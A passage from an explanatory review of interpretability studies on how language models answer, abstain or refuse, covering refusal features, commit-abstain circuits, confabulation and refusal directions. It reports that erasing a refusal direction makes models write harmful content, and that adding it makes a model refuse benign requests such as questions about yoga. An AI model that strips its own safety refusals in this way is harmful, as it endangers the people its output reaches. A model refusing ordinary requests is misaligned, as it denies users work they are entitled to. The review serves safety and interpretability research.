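The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of the questions, so the model usually still represented which option was right. But the heads that select the answer no longer attended reliably to that option. They gave both options similar attention, often slightly more to the wrong one.

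The researchers traced this to a single feature, which they named "refuse and redirect" because in ordinary conversations it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. At the reading token, this feature forms a strongly negative pair with "harm detection" features on the options, with a strength 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The "refuse and redirect" feature hardly interacts with the "correct answer" feature. The correct option presumably loses attention because, given the user's stated purpose, it is the more harmful of the two.

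Suppose the usual pairing scores the correct option 3 points higher than the other option. The correct option then gets 95% of the attention that goes to the two. If the harm pairing lowers its score by 3.5, its share falls to 38%, and the head mostly carries the wrong letter forward.

Suppressing the "refuse-and-redirect" feature recovered about 58 of the 67 lost answers. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same result. This is good evidence that the feature acts through attention, since the rest of the model still received it unchanged. Reducing "harm detection" on the correct option didn't reliably restore the right answer, but boosting it on the wrong option did in many cases. Anthropic suggests that the representation of harm may be spread over many features and layers, in which case removing one feature would leave the others in place.

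An accuracy of 48.1% on two-option questions is close to chance, whereas a model that always withheld the correct answer would score near zero. The heads could be picking almost at random, or the model could be withholding the correct answer on about half of the questions and answering the rest normally. The similar attention to both options favours the first explanation, but the average doesn't rule out the second.

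The heads in this experiment keep copying a letter, often the wrong one, so this isn't a no-op. As in the Gemma 2 result, a signal about whether to answer changes the query-key circuit of heads that would otherwise fetch the answer. The signal changes the key of the attended token in Gemma 2 and the query of the attending token in Haiku.

The base model answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements, so the effect depends on later training. The researchers also found signs of similar interactions when users described medical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis, or asked for help with a fake invoice. In both cases the model steered the user towards an alternative. Like the results in the August note, these are preliminary and come from one model.

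A default can also depend very little on attention. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added a steering vector for some concept to Gemma 3 27B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" unless earlier features that respond to the added vector suppress them. Resetting the top-ranked gates to their normal activity cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The pattern was much weaker in the base model, so this default too seems to develop mainly in later training. Removing the refusal direction did not eliminate it. Disabling individual attention layers had little effect, but disabling just the feed-forward block in layer 45 cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

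## Answering as the default: the commit-abstain study and Qwen3

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person only after features for familiar names suppress its "can't answer" features. Two studies from late 2026 describe models that do the opposite, answering unless something stops them. One study covers ten models, and the other focuses on Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba.

### Measuring the choice before the first word

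In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about topics such as unsolved problems and future events. In SQuAD 2.0, they come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. In MuSiQue, they require facts from several documents, one of which is missing.

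The study looks at the model's logits just before it writes its first token. A logit is the raw score a token gets before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is the best answering logit minus the best abstaining logit:

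$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) \;-\; \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ on question $x$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of 17 abstaining tokens, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the rest of the vocabulary. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable KUQ question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, which makes the top answering token about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to write 97.6% of the time.

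The margin is usually lower for unanswerable questions. If you pick one question of each kind at random, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time (a mean AUROC of 0.811, where chance is 0.5). So the models have some information about which questions they can't answer, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

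These error rates don't by themselves show that answering is the default, because the models also leaned towards declining 29% of the answerable questions. Averaged over the ten models, the balance depends heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 10% | 42% |

Some of the labels are also debatable. KUQ labels one question as unanswerable that is about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B replied that they could, which doesn't seem unreasonable. In a SQuAD example, Ministral 3 3B was given a passage stating that many of the Labour party's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament. When asked whose key figures did return, it replied that Labour's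 did not. The study counts this as an unsupported answer, but AbstentionBench would probably count it as abstention.

### Finding the circuit

The residual stream is a sum, so the margin also splits into a sum with one term for each attention head and feed-forward block. To find out which of these components matter, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each candidate's output by a gate, a number between zero and one. These gates are measuring tools attached to a finished model, unlike the gates built into Qwen3.5. The model's own weights stayed fixed while the gates were trained:

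1. Train the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Continue the training with an added pressure that pushes every gate open.
3. Return to the end of step 1 and continue with an added pressure that pushes every gate shut.

The gate of an irrelevant component follows the pressure. Nguyen and colleagues call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open in step 3 and abstention-promoting if its gate stays shut in step 2. They ran this procedure from ten random starting points and kept components that got the same label in at least eight runs. The resulting commit-abstain circuit contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components, and about a quarter of those are feed-forward blocks.

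By 60% of the way through the layers, components that promote commitment outnumbered those that promote abstention in all ten models. The two groups were nearly equal in number by the end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that early components build up a commitment to answer and later ones correct it too weakly.

However, a component's label doesn't always match the direction in which it pushes. The training keeps a gate open if the component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that adds 0 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would therefore be labelled commitment-promoting, even though it only pushes towards declining. The paper gives the reverse case, a component that adds +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones, which gets the abstention label even though it pushes towards answering on both.

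A measurement that doesn't rely on the labels gives better support for the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues added up the contributions layer by layer and found that the running total favoured answering until about 80% depth, even on questions the model went on to decline. The total for those questions then fell sharply. We would expect this if answering is the default. But the sum counts only what each component adds directly to the final logits. If an early head passes evidence of a missing fact to a later block, the sum attributes the effect to the later block, so abstention may begin earlier than the totals suggest.

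The pattern appears both in Qwen 3.5, whose heads have explicit off switches, and in Llama 3, whose heads don't, so it doesn't seem to depend on how a model idles its heads. Nguyen and colleagues didn't report where the circuit's heads attend, so the late corrections could be weak because some of those heads attend mostly to a sink, or for an unrelated reason.

### Removing and amplifying the components

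Removing the commitment-promoting components made answering more common, when it should have made it less common. On average, 31.7% of questions flipped from declining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. This makes sense if many of those components push towards declining unanswerable questions. Removing the abstention-promoting components also caused more flips towards answering (17.1%) than towards declining (7.8%).

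Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of each group by a constant. The table shows the two kinds of error, averaged over the ten models:

| Multiplier | Answerable questions declined, commitment group amplified | Unanswerable questions answered, abstention group amplified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 26.3% |

At a multiplier of 3, the commitment and abstention groups are about equally effective. At 1,000, the commitment group nearly eliminates its kind of error, while the abstention group has almost no effect. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstention signals alone are too weak to guarantee that a model declines.

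The asymmetry may instead come from the scoring, which counts any token outside the list of 17 as an answer. When a component's output is 1,000 times its usual size, RMSNorm shrinks everything else in the stream to almost nothing, and the model may well favour a token that has little to do with the question. A model this badly disrupted will usually count as answering. The same bias could explain some of the flips after components were removed. The asymmetry also isn't universal, since amplifying by 1,000 in Gemma 3 12B cut both kinds of error by roughly two thirds.

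### A better decision from the same signals

The circuit is useful even if its labels are doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network that used the circuit's individual contributions to predict whether a question was answerable. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the sign of the margin, and it reduced the rate of declining answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit was right only about 69% of the time, no better than the margin. On two benchmarks not used in training, the first network's average gain was 6.9 points.

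Adding all the contributions into one margin therefore discards information the model has. But some of the gain may come from recognising a type of question. Accuracy rose by about 22 points on KUQ, whose questions about unsolved problems probably differ from ordinary ones in topic and wording, but by only 7 or 8 on the other two benchmarks. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before replying. These models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain.

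### Qwen3 declines only after its cutoff

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei looked for the same choice in Qwen3-1.7B. Tests of what a model knows often compare easy old facts with events after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A classifier that seems to detect ignorance on such a test may only be detecting recent dates. Kazei's benchmark, ConfabQA, therefore adds obscure pre-cutoff facts, which the model probably saw in training but often gets wrong. ConfabQA has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema.

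| Questions | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure facts | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| Events after the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

On questions about facts from before its cutoff, Qwen3 gave 156 wrong answers and never declined. For example, it named Theodore Roosevelt as the 27th US president instead of William Howard Taft. It declined 147 times, always on questions about events after the cutoff, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. Most of these responses begin with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Something about recent dates, rather than simply lacking the answer, seems to trigger declining in this model.

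Kazei also searched a sparse autoencoder's 32,768 features for ones that mark each outcome. One feature was active on every declined question and promoted the opening word "As". It was also active on 49% of the wrong answers, so its activity alone doesn't make the model decline. Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers, and the strongest candidates responded to topics such as film awards. Kazei concludes that Qwen3 attempts an answer by default and invents one when the fact is missing. The search supports this only weakly, because the autoencoder captured about half of the variation in the model's states and could have missed a feature that marks wrong answers.

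An automated check of ConfabQA found 22 questions with a wrong reference answer or a false premise, and 107 of the dataset's supposedly recent events took place before the stated cutoff. These errors affect which answers count as correct more than which replies count as declining. They don't change the main finding that Qwen3 declined none of the older questions.

### An opening is not a refusal

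Kazei calls all 147 of these replies refusals, although they have nothing to do with harmful requests. To see whether an internal signal causes them, Kazei trained a classifier on the state at the last token of the prompt to tell declined questions from wrongly answered ones. Kazei then used the classifier's direction as a steering vector, adding it once, after the final layer, on 30 recent questions that Qwen3 had answered wrongly.

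| Length of the added vector, relative to the state | Replies with a refusal opening | Replies judged to be refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

Strong enough steering always produced a refusal opening, but less than a third of the full replies were refusals. Asked who directed *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the unsteered model named Luis Llosa. The steered model began "As of 2024" but then named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

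Forcing the first word worked just as well as steering. When Kazei left the state alone and made the model begin with "As", 37% of the replies were refusals, and with "No", 27% were. This is expected because the vector was added after the final layer, where the state is used only to choose the next token and no later token can attend to it. Steering there can change the rest of the reply only by changing its first word. The experiment therefore shows how Qwen3 continues after a refusal opening, but not what normally makes it decline.

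Pushing the other way had a larger effect. With a vector 1.2 times as long as the state, the model no longer opened with a refusal on any of 30 questions it had declined, and it answered 77% of them wrongly. The same push left 93% of originally correct answers correct. The direction evidently controls how a reply opens and has little to do with whether the model knows the fact.

In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei added the vector in a middle layer, so later layers could process it and later tokens could attend to the result. A vector six times as long as the state turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals. Vectors 0.3 and 0.9 times as long as the state turned 30% and 40% into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random vectors. Gemma therefore showed a gap similar to Qwen3's at moderate strengths.

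The gap also occurs without steering. Llama 3.2 3B gave only 12 wrong answers about recent events, and all 12 began like a refusal. A typical one says that the model isn't aware of any information and then continues "However, I can tell you that". Replies that count as refusals can also contain made-up claims. Asked who became Treasury Secretary in January 2025, Qwen3 replied that there was no Secretary of the Treasury. A stricter AI grader with web access reclassified 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers.

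This is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the first-token margin predicted the whole reply 97.6% of the time. An opening the model produces on its own predicts the reply well because the model was already going to decline or answer, but forcing an opening from outside leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. The amplification experiments also changed the margin from outside, and their error rates are based on the margin rather than on full replies, so they may overstate how many replies would change.

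### Why the two accounts differ

The obvious explanation is that developers trained different model families to behave differently. The evidence is messier than that. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked twelve models from four families about Polish people and places. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined the features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B. Together with the other two studies, they give these rates of declining:

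| Model | Questions | Declined | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown players, films, cities and songs | 33% | Che and Li |
| Gemma 2 2B | Events after the cutoff, excluding correct answers | 55% | Kazei |
| Gemma 3 4B | Passage lacks the answer | 40% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 4B | One document missing | 90% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 12B | Unknown Polish names | 73% | Brzezinka |
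| Llama 3.2 3B | Events after the cutoff, excluding correct answers | 98% | Kazei |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Passage lacks the answer | 49% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Events after the cutoff, excluding correct answers | 37% | Kazei |

Kazei treats Gemma 2 as a model that declines by default, while Nguyen and colleagues include Gemma 3 among those that build up a commitment to answer. These are different generations, but even within one model, a default measured on one kind of question may not hold for another. Llama 3.2 3B declined almost every question about recent events but answered about half of the SQuAD questions whose passage lacked the answer. A passage on the right topic may seem sufficient to the model, whereas a recent date is an easy cue to learn.

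Chat training probably explains much of the difference in how often models decline the same questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, Llama 3.2 3B declined 63%, Qwen3-1.7B 1.7% and Qwen3-4B 1.6%. Size doesn't account for the difference, since the Llama model is between the two Qwen3 models in size. Kazei points out that Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. The families also differ in data and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chat training.

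Brzezinka's results fit this explanation. Activations differed between real and invented names in all four families, but only Gemma 4 12B declined on its own. Qwen3-14B made up answers to obscure questions. Adding a familiarity direction to Gemma 4 12B with one sign raised the rate of declining on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and adding it with the opposite sign lowered the rate on unknown names from 73% to zero. The difference in activations seems to have affected declining only in the Gemma family.

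The studies also use "default" for different things. In Haiku, it means that the chat format alone activates the "can't answer" features. Nguyen and colleagues track whether answering or abstaining is ahead in the direct contributions to the logits at each layer. Both accounts could be true of the same model if a "can't answer" feature is active early but affects the logits only in the last layers. ConfabQA's older questions can't distinguish the accounts either. The question about the 27th president, for example, contains no unfamiliar name, so even a model that declines by default might answer it wrongly, just as Haiku gave a wrong answer when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy.

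Che and Li ran the more direct test that had been missing for Gemma 2, making a familiar name look unfamiliar to the model. They paired questions about known and unknown names and copied the activity of the known-entity feature from the unknown name to the known one. If that feature normally suppresses a default tendency to decline, the model should now decline about as often as it does for unknown names. The swap produced only 5% of the difference in declining between known and unknown names, and copying the unknown-entity feature instead produced 12%. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

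Che and Li still reproduced the strong steering effect that Ferrando and colleagues reported. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the rate at which Gemma 2 declined to answer about unknown names from 33% to 79%, but this pushed the feature far beyond its natural range. Setting it to a high but natural value changed the rate by just 1.5 percentage points. The published features therefore seem to be a way to steer Gemma 2 more than the main cause of its normal behavior.

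The direction from the average state for known names to the average state for unknown names had a larger effect than a single feature. Copying a state's position along this direction from unknown to known names produced 27% of the difference in Gemma 2 2B and 89% in Llama 3.1 8B. So in Llama, a loss of familiarity is almost enough to make the model decline. This doesn't establish whether Llama answers or declines by default, because removing a signal that permits an answer and adding one that prevents it are the same edit along a single direction.

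## The refusal direction, and whether all kinds of declining share it

In Llama 3.1 8B, a change along one direction was almost enough to make the model decline questions about familiar names. Arditi and colleagues had already found a single direction with a similar effect on harmful requests. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and chose one difference-in-means vector for each model.

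Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction, the models refused much less often and wrote harmful content. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests that they normally answer. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

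The size of the effect varied between models. On another 159 harmful requests, erasing the direction raised the share that Qwen 14B answered from 9.5% to 84.3%, but in Llama 2 7B the share rose only from zero to 22.6%. Llama 2's standard instructions contain safety guidelines, which seem to have kept much of its refusal in place even without the direction.

The edit had little effect on most other abilities. The table shows scores before and after it in the largest model of each family:

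| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

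Only the TruthfulQA score fell in every model. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark asks about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. The direction might also contribute to a model's caution about facts it hasn't learned, and later experiments support this.

These results show that the direction is enough to cause refusal and that most refusals depend on it. They don't show that it is the only such direction, or what it represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. Gemma's reply about yoga fits that reading because it included a false claim of danger as well as a refusal.

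### Many directions with the same effect

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found refusal directions by training vectors to change refusal while preserving answers to harmless requests, rather than by averaging activations. Across seven models, erasing a difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, while erasing a trained direction lowered them by 3.1. So part of the drop from erasing the difference-in-means direction comes from content that the averages pick up and that refusal doesn't need.

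They also found whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every mixture of a few perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with no negative weights:

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \text{not all zero}\}$$

A made-up example shows how this can be compatible with the single-direction result. Suppose a model refuses whenever two signals, $a$ and $b$, add up to more than 10. On harmful requests both are 8, and on harmless ones both are 2. The difference-in-means vector is then (6, 6). Adding it to a harmless request brings the total to 16, so the model refuses. Erasing its direction from a harmful request leaves both signals at zero, so the model complies.

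But $a$ alone would pass the same tests. Raising it by 7 on a harmless request gives a total of 11, and erasing it on a harmful one leaves 8. The same is true of $b$, and any mixture that raises both signals also causes refusal if the push is large enough. A mixture that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount leaves the total unchanged, which is why the cone excludes negative weights.

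Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because erasing one in an early layer may change how strongly later layers write the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass only if erasing either one leaves the other undisturbed across the layers. They found several refusal directions that pass, so at least some models seem to have more than one route to refusal. However, a vector trained to produce an effect may use a route the model seldom takes on its own. The features for unknown names in Gemma 2 were much better for steering the model than for explaining its normal behaviour, and the same could be true of these refusal directions.

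### Eleven reasons to decline

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 kinds of declining in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some involve harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others involve requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as human. In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, and the paper describes 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.98, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

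The typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 between vectors is weak evidence that the categories share anything to do with refusal. Ten of the 11 vectors are a category's average minus the average for the same pool of benign prompts, and subtracting the same average can itself make vectors similar. If the averages for two categories and the benign pool were perpendicular to each other and equal in length, subtracting the benign average from the other two would give vectors with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5.

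Better evidence comes from steering. At the highest strength tested on Gemma, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and benign prompts. The paper concludes that all 11 act like one control knob. This conclusion is a little too strong, because refusal rates near 100% can't differ much, and the directions did differ at a moderate strength. The four unrelated to safety made Gemma refuse 38% to 40% of benign prompts, and the other seven made it refuse 56% to 82%.

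The directions also changed the reason the model gave. Steered with the direction for incomplete requests and asked how to steal money from an old lady, one model replied that it couldn't understand the question. The table shows the most common type of reply to harmful requests under four of the directions, and its share:

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
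| Requests that treat the model as human | The model's limits, 100% | Harm, 48% | Harm, 64% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Questions with no determinate answer | The model's limits, 92% | Harm, 48% | The model's limits, 80% |
| Hate speech | Harm, 72% | Harm, 88% | Harm, 100% |

In Gemma, the reason mostly follows the direction. In the other two models, it often follows the request instead, which makes sense because all the test requests were harmful.

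The paper explains this with sparse-autoencoder features. It ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 for each category. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, were on all 11 lists. The paper calls these a shared core and says a smaller set of features is responsible for the style of refusal. The overlap may be inflated, though, because only a small fraction of the features are active at any one token. Lists this long could include many features that are never active there, and those would match across categories automatically.

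The evidence from erasing directions is also unclear, because the paper reports it inconsistently. It says that a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 70% to 87% of refusals, while most single-category directions removed far fewer. But in its detailed results, those figures belong to vectors computed in other ways, and the mixed directions removed only 27% to 46% on average. The steering results are therefore the best support for a shared component.

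### Judging harm and refusing

A refusal vector may partly encode the model's assessment of the request rather than its decision to decline. *There Is More to Refusal* cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Information about harm may be present in earlier layers and at the last token of the user's request, before the position where the reply begins. The same paper also cites Zhang and Sun (2026), who split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal.

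This separation helps to reconcile the other results. Suppose a model first detects what is wrong with a request, such as a weapon, a private address or a missing detail. These signals all increase a common tendency to decline, and other features determine the reason the model gives. Averaging over harmful prompts would then combine all of this into one vector. Adding that vector causes refusal because it contains the common part, and adding any of the many other vectors that contain this part would do the same. Vectors for different categories can point in different directions because they also contain the topic and the reason.

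On this account, "the refusal direction" is a useful name for a vector that controls refusal, but it doesn't refer to a single thing inside the model. It is also unclear how much declining a harmful request has in common with declining for lack of knowledge.

### Ambiguity, ignorance and harm in matched questions

Itai and colleagues compared how Qwen3-4B abstains when a question is unclear, when it lacks the knowledge to answer, and when a request is harmful. They used matched pairs of prompts, such as a question about *Pride and Prejudice* and one about the invented *Starlight Reverie*, instead of comparing each kind of abstention with the same average over benign prompts. Another language model made the pairs by altering real questions and requests.

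The pairs are better matched for some reasons for declining than for others. An unclear question often differs from its clear version by a single word, whereas a harmful prompt about picking a lock has almost nothing in common with a harmless one about planning meals. The harm direction therefore still contains a good deal of information about topic, which may be partly why harmful and harmless prompts were the easiest to tell apart. In the middle layers, a measure comparing the distance between two groups with the spread within them peaked at 2.65 for harm and 1.15 for missing knowledge, but showed no clear rise for ambiguity.

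Itai and colleagues tested each direction on 128 new pairs per reason. Steering in some middle layers changed abstention as expected for all three reasons, except that adding the harm direction couldn't increase refusal of harmful requests because the model already refused all of them. Random vectors of the same length had no clear effect.

They excluded many early layers because steering there, at the strength used for their main results, made more than 10% of the replies collapse, for example into endless repetition. This probably happened because residual stream vectors are usually shorter in early layers, so an added vector of fixed length makes up more of the next block's input. The results therefore don't show that the directions matter only in the middle layers.

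Each direction also affected at least one other kind of abstention. Steering with the direction for missing knowledge or for harm changed all three kinds. Steering with the direction for ambiguity changed abstention from missing knowledge but not refusal of harmful requests. When Itai and colleagues asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the unsteered model didn't recall such a character. When they subtracted the harm direction, the model named an actress it had made up. In another case, subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model name an author for the national anthem of Pineworth, a country that doesn't exist.

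The directions themselves were not very similar. At the layers where each worked best, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 for missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. Two random directions in Qwen3-4B would have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, although a few very large channels can raise the similarity of otherwise unrelated vectors.

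Such small cosines can still go with noticeable cross-effects. Suppose two directions of length one each combine a shared component $c$ with a component of their own, all at right angles:

$$r_1 = \sqrt{p}\,c + \sqrt{1-p}\,s_1, \qquad r_2 = \sqrt{p}\,c + \sqrt{1-p}\,s_2, \qquad r_1 \cdot r_2 = p$$

The two directions have a cosine of 0.19, so moving one unit along either moves the state $\sqrt{0.19} \approx 0.44$ units along their shared component. If that component drives the decision to decline, steering along either direction will also affect the other kind of abstention.

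The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't explain why the effects are asymmetric. The asymmetry may arise because, from the middle layers on, the average states for harmful and harmless requests were farther apart than the corresponding averages for the other two reasons for declining. A push of a given length therefore covers less of the distance between refusing and complying. The ambiguity direction also overlaps least with the harm direction, so subtracting it may not be enough to undo a refusal.

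### A much larger overlap in another study

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, report a far higher cosine similarity between declining for lack of knowledge and declining on safety grounds. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and a format, such as asking how to find someone's phone number. In each set, one prompt names a fictional or otherwise unsupported target, another names a real but sensitive target, and each of these two has a matched control that the model should answer. They tested versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and copies of each they had trained to decline for both reasons.

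In these six models, the two directions reached a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79, a quarter to halfway through the layers. Three differences in method could account for much of the gap with Itai and colleagues' 0.19:

- Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six models declined both problem prompts and answered both controls. Itai and colleagues sorted prompts by content, so their averages can include unanswerable questions that Qwen3-4B went on to answer.
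- All four prompts in a set share a topic. If both controls replace a private person with a public institution, say, both directions will contain that change as well as the change from answering to declining.
- Son and colleagues report the layer where the two directions agree most, while Itai and colleagues report the layers where steering works best.

Son and colleagues checked whether shared templates explain the similarity. The model's states for the two declined prompts were less alike than its states for the two controls, so shared wording doesn't make the declined prompts look especially similar. But this check compares whole states rather than the changes between them, so it doesn't rule out the second explanation.

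They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common one. This adds little, because they define the common direction as the one halfway between the two, so the figure follows from the cosine between them and would be 0.71 even if they were perpendicular.

Their classifiers provide separate evidence. One trained to tell refused harmful prompts from their controls was also right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts. One trained on the knowledge prompts was right on only 58% to 63% of the harmful prompts and their controls, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that the safety direction contains more of the shared signal, and that features specific to each reason matter mainly in later layers. They describe this as committing to a refusal and then specifying its grounds. The lower accuracy could also arise if the shared signal is equally strong in both cases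 but the classifier's cutoff is wrong for harmful prompts.

### A signal to decline, or the same opening words

Replies that decline often begin with similar words whatever the reason for declining, so the shared component might only be preparation for an opening such as "I'm sorry". Itai and colleagues and Son and colleagues both computed their directions at the last token of the prompt, where the model uses its final state to choose the next word. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found a direction in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B that mainly reflects the opening the model is about to write, but did not test whether it is the same as the safety-refusal direction.

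Several results suggest that the overlap involves more than opening words. Itai and colleagues mainly ran Qwen3-4B in a mode where it writes out its reasoning before it replies, so the first word after the prompt begins the reasoning rather than an apology. Steering changed both the reasoning and the answer. For example, the model began to describe a question as ambiguous. When they switched the reasoning off, the effects followed almost the same pattern across layers, with a correlation of about 0.94. The overlap that Son and colleagues found also peaks long before the final layers. The 11 directions in Gemma caused refusal at similarly high rates even when the replies began differently.

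None of this is conclusive. The steering vector may still act when the model finishes reasoning and begins its answer. A better test would be to train a model to decline harmful requests in completely different words from those it uses to decline questions about facts it doesn't know, then check whether the two directions still overlap.

In some reasoning models the distinction may not matter much. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) took requests that a model sometimes refused and resampled its reasoning from different points. In a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often settled the outcome. One first sentence could lead almost always to refusal, and another with nearly the same meaning almost always to compliance. A vector that changed only that sentence would, in effect, be a signal to decline.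 In gpt-oss-20b the outcome emerged more gradually.

On balance, the evidence suggests that different kinds of declining share a modest signal, present by the middle layers. Preparing similar opening words probably increases the overlap at the end of the prompt.

### What editing refusal removes, leaves and damages

Erasing a direction computed from harmful requests removes safety refusals more thoroughly than other kinds. In *There Is More to Refusal*, Gemma still refused 0% to 15% of the prompts it had previously refused in each safety-related category. It still refused 34% to 45% of previously refused requests that were incomplete, impossible to answer, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. Refusal of benign prompts fell to almost zero.

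Such an edit probably leaves much of the model's knowledge of harm in place. If models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, a model can still register that a request is harmful after it has lost the tendency to refuse. The closest direct test concerns political censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) studied how open models handle topics that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Frank removed the direction for political sensitivity from four models, and three of them then gave accurate answers. Those three already had the facts but had been trained not to state them.

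Frank also shows how easily researchers can overestimate what a model represents. With 48 prompts and thousands of numbers per state, a classifier could separate the prompts perfectly even after Frank shuffled the labels. A classifier that finds "harm" in an edited model is therefore informative only if it also works on new examples. Frank's classifiers did generalise, with 94% to 100% accuracy on political topics left out of training, but those tests used unedited models and didn't concern harmful requests.

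The fourth model in Frank's experiment made up answers 72% of the time, often giving the wrong historical events. Frank concludes that its factual knowledge and censorship were entangled. The political and safety directions were almost perpendicular in models from three labs, with a cosine of about 0.05, but had a cosine of 0.93 in the early layers of a model from a fourth lab. An edit aimed at one kind of withholding could therefore leave the other intact in one model and damage it in another.

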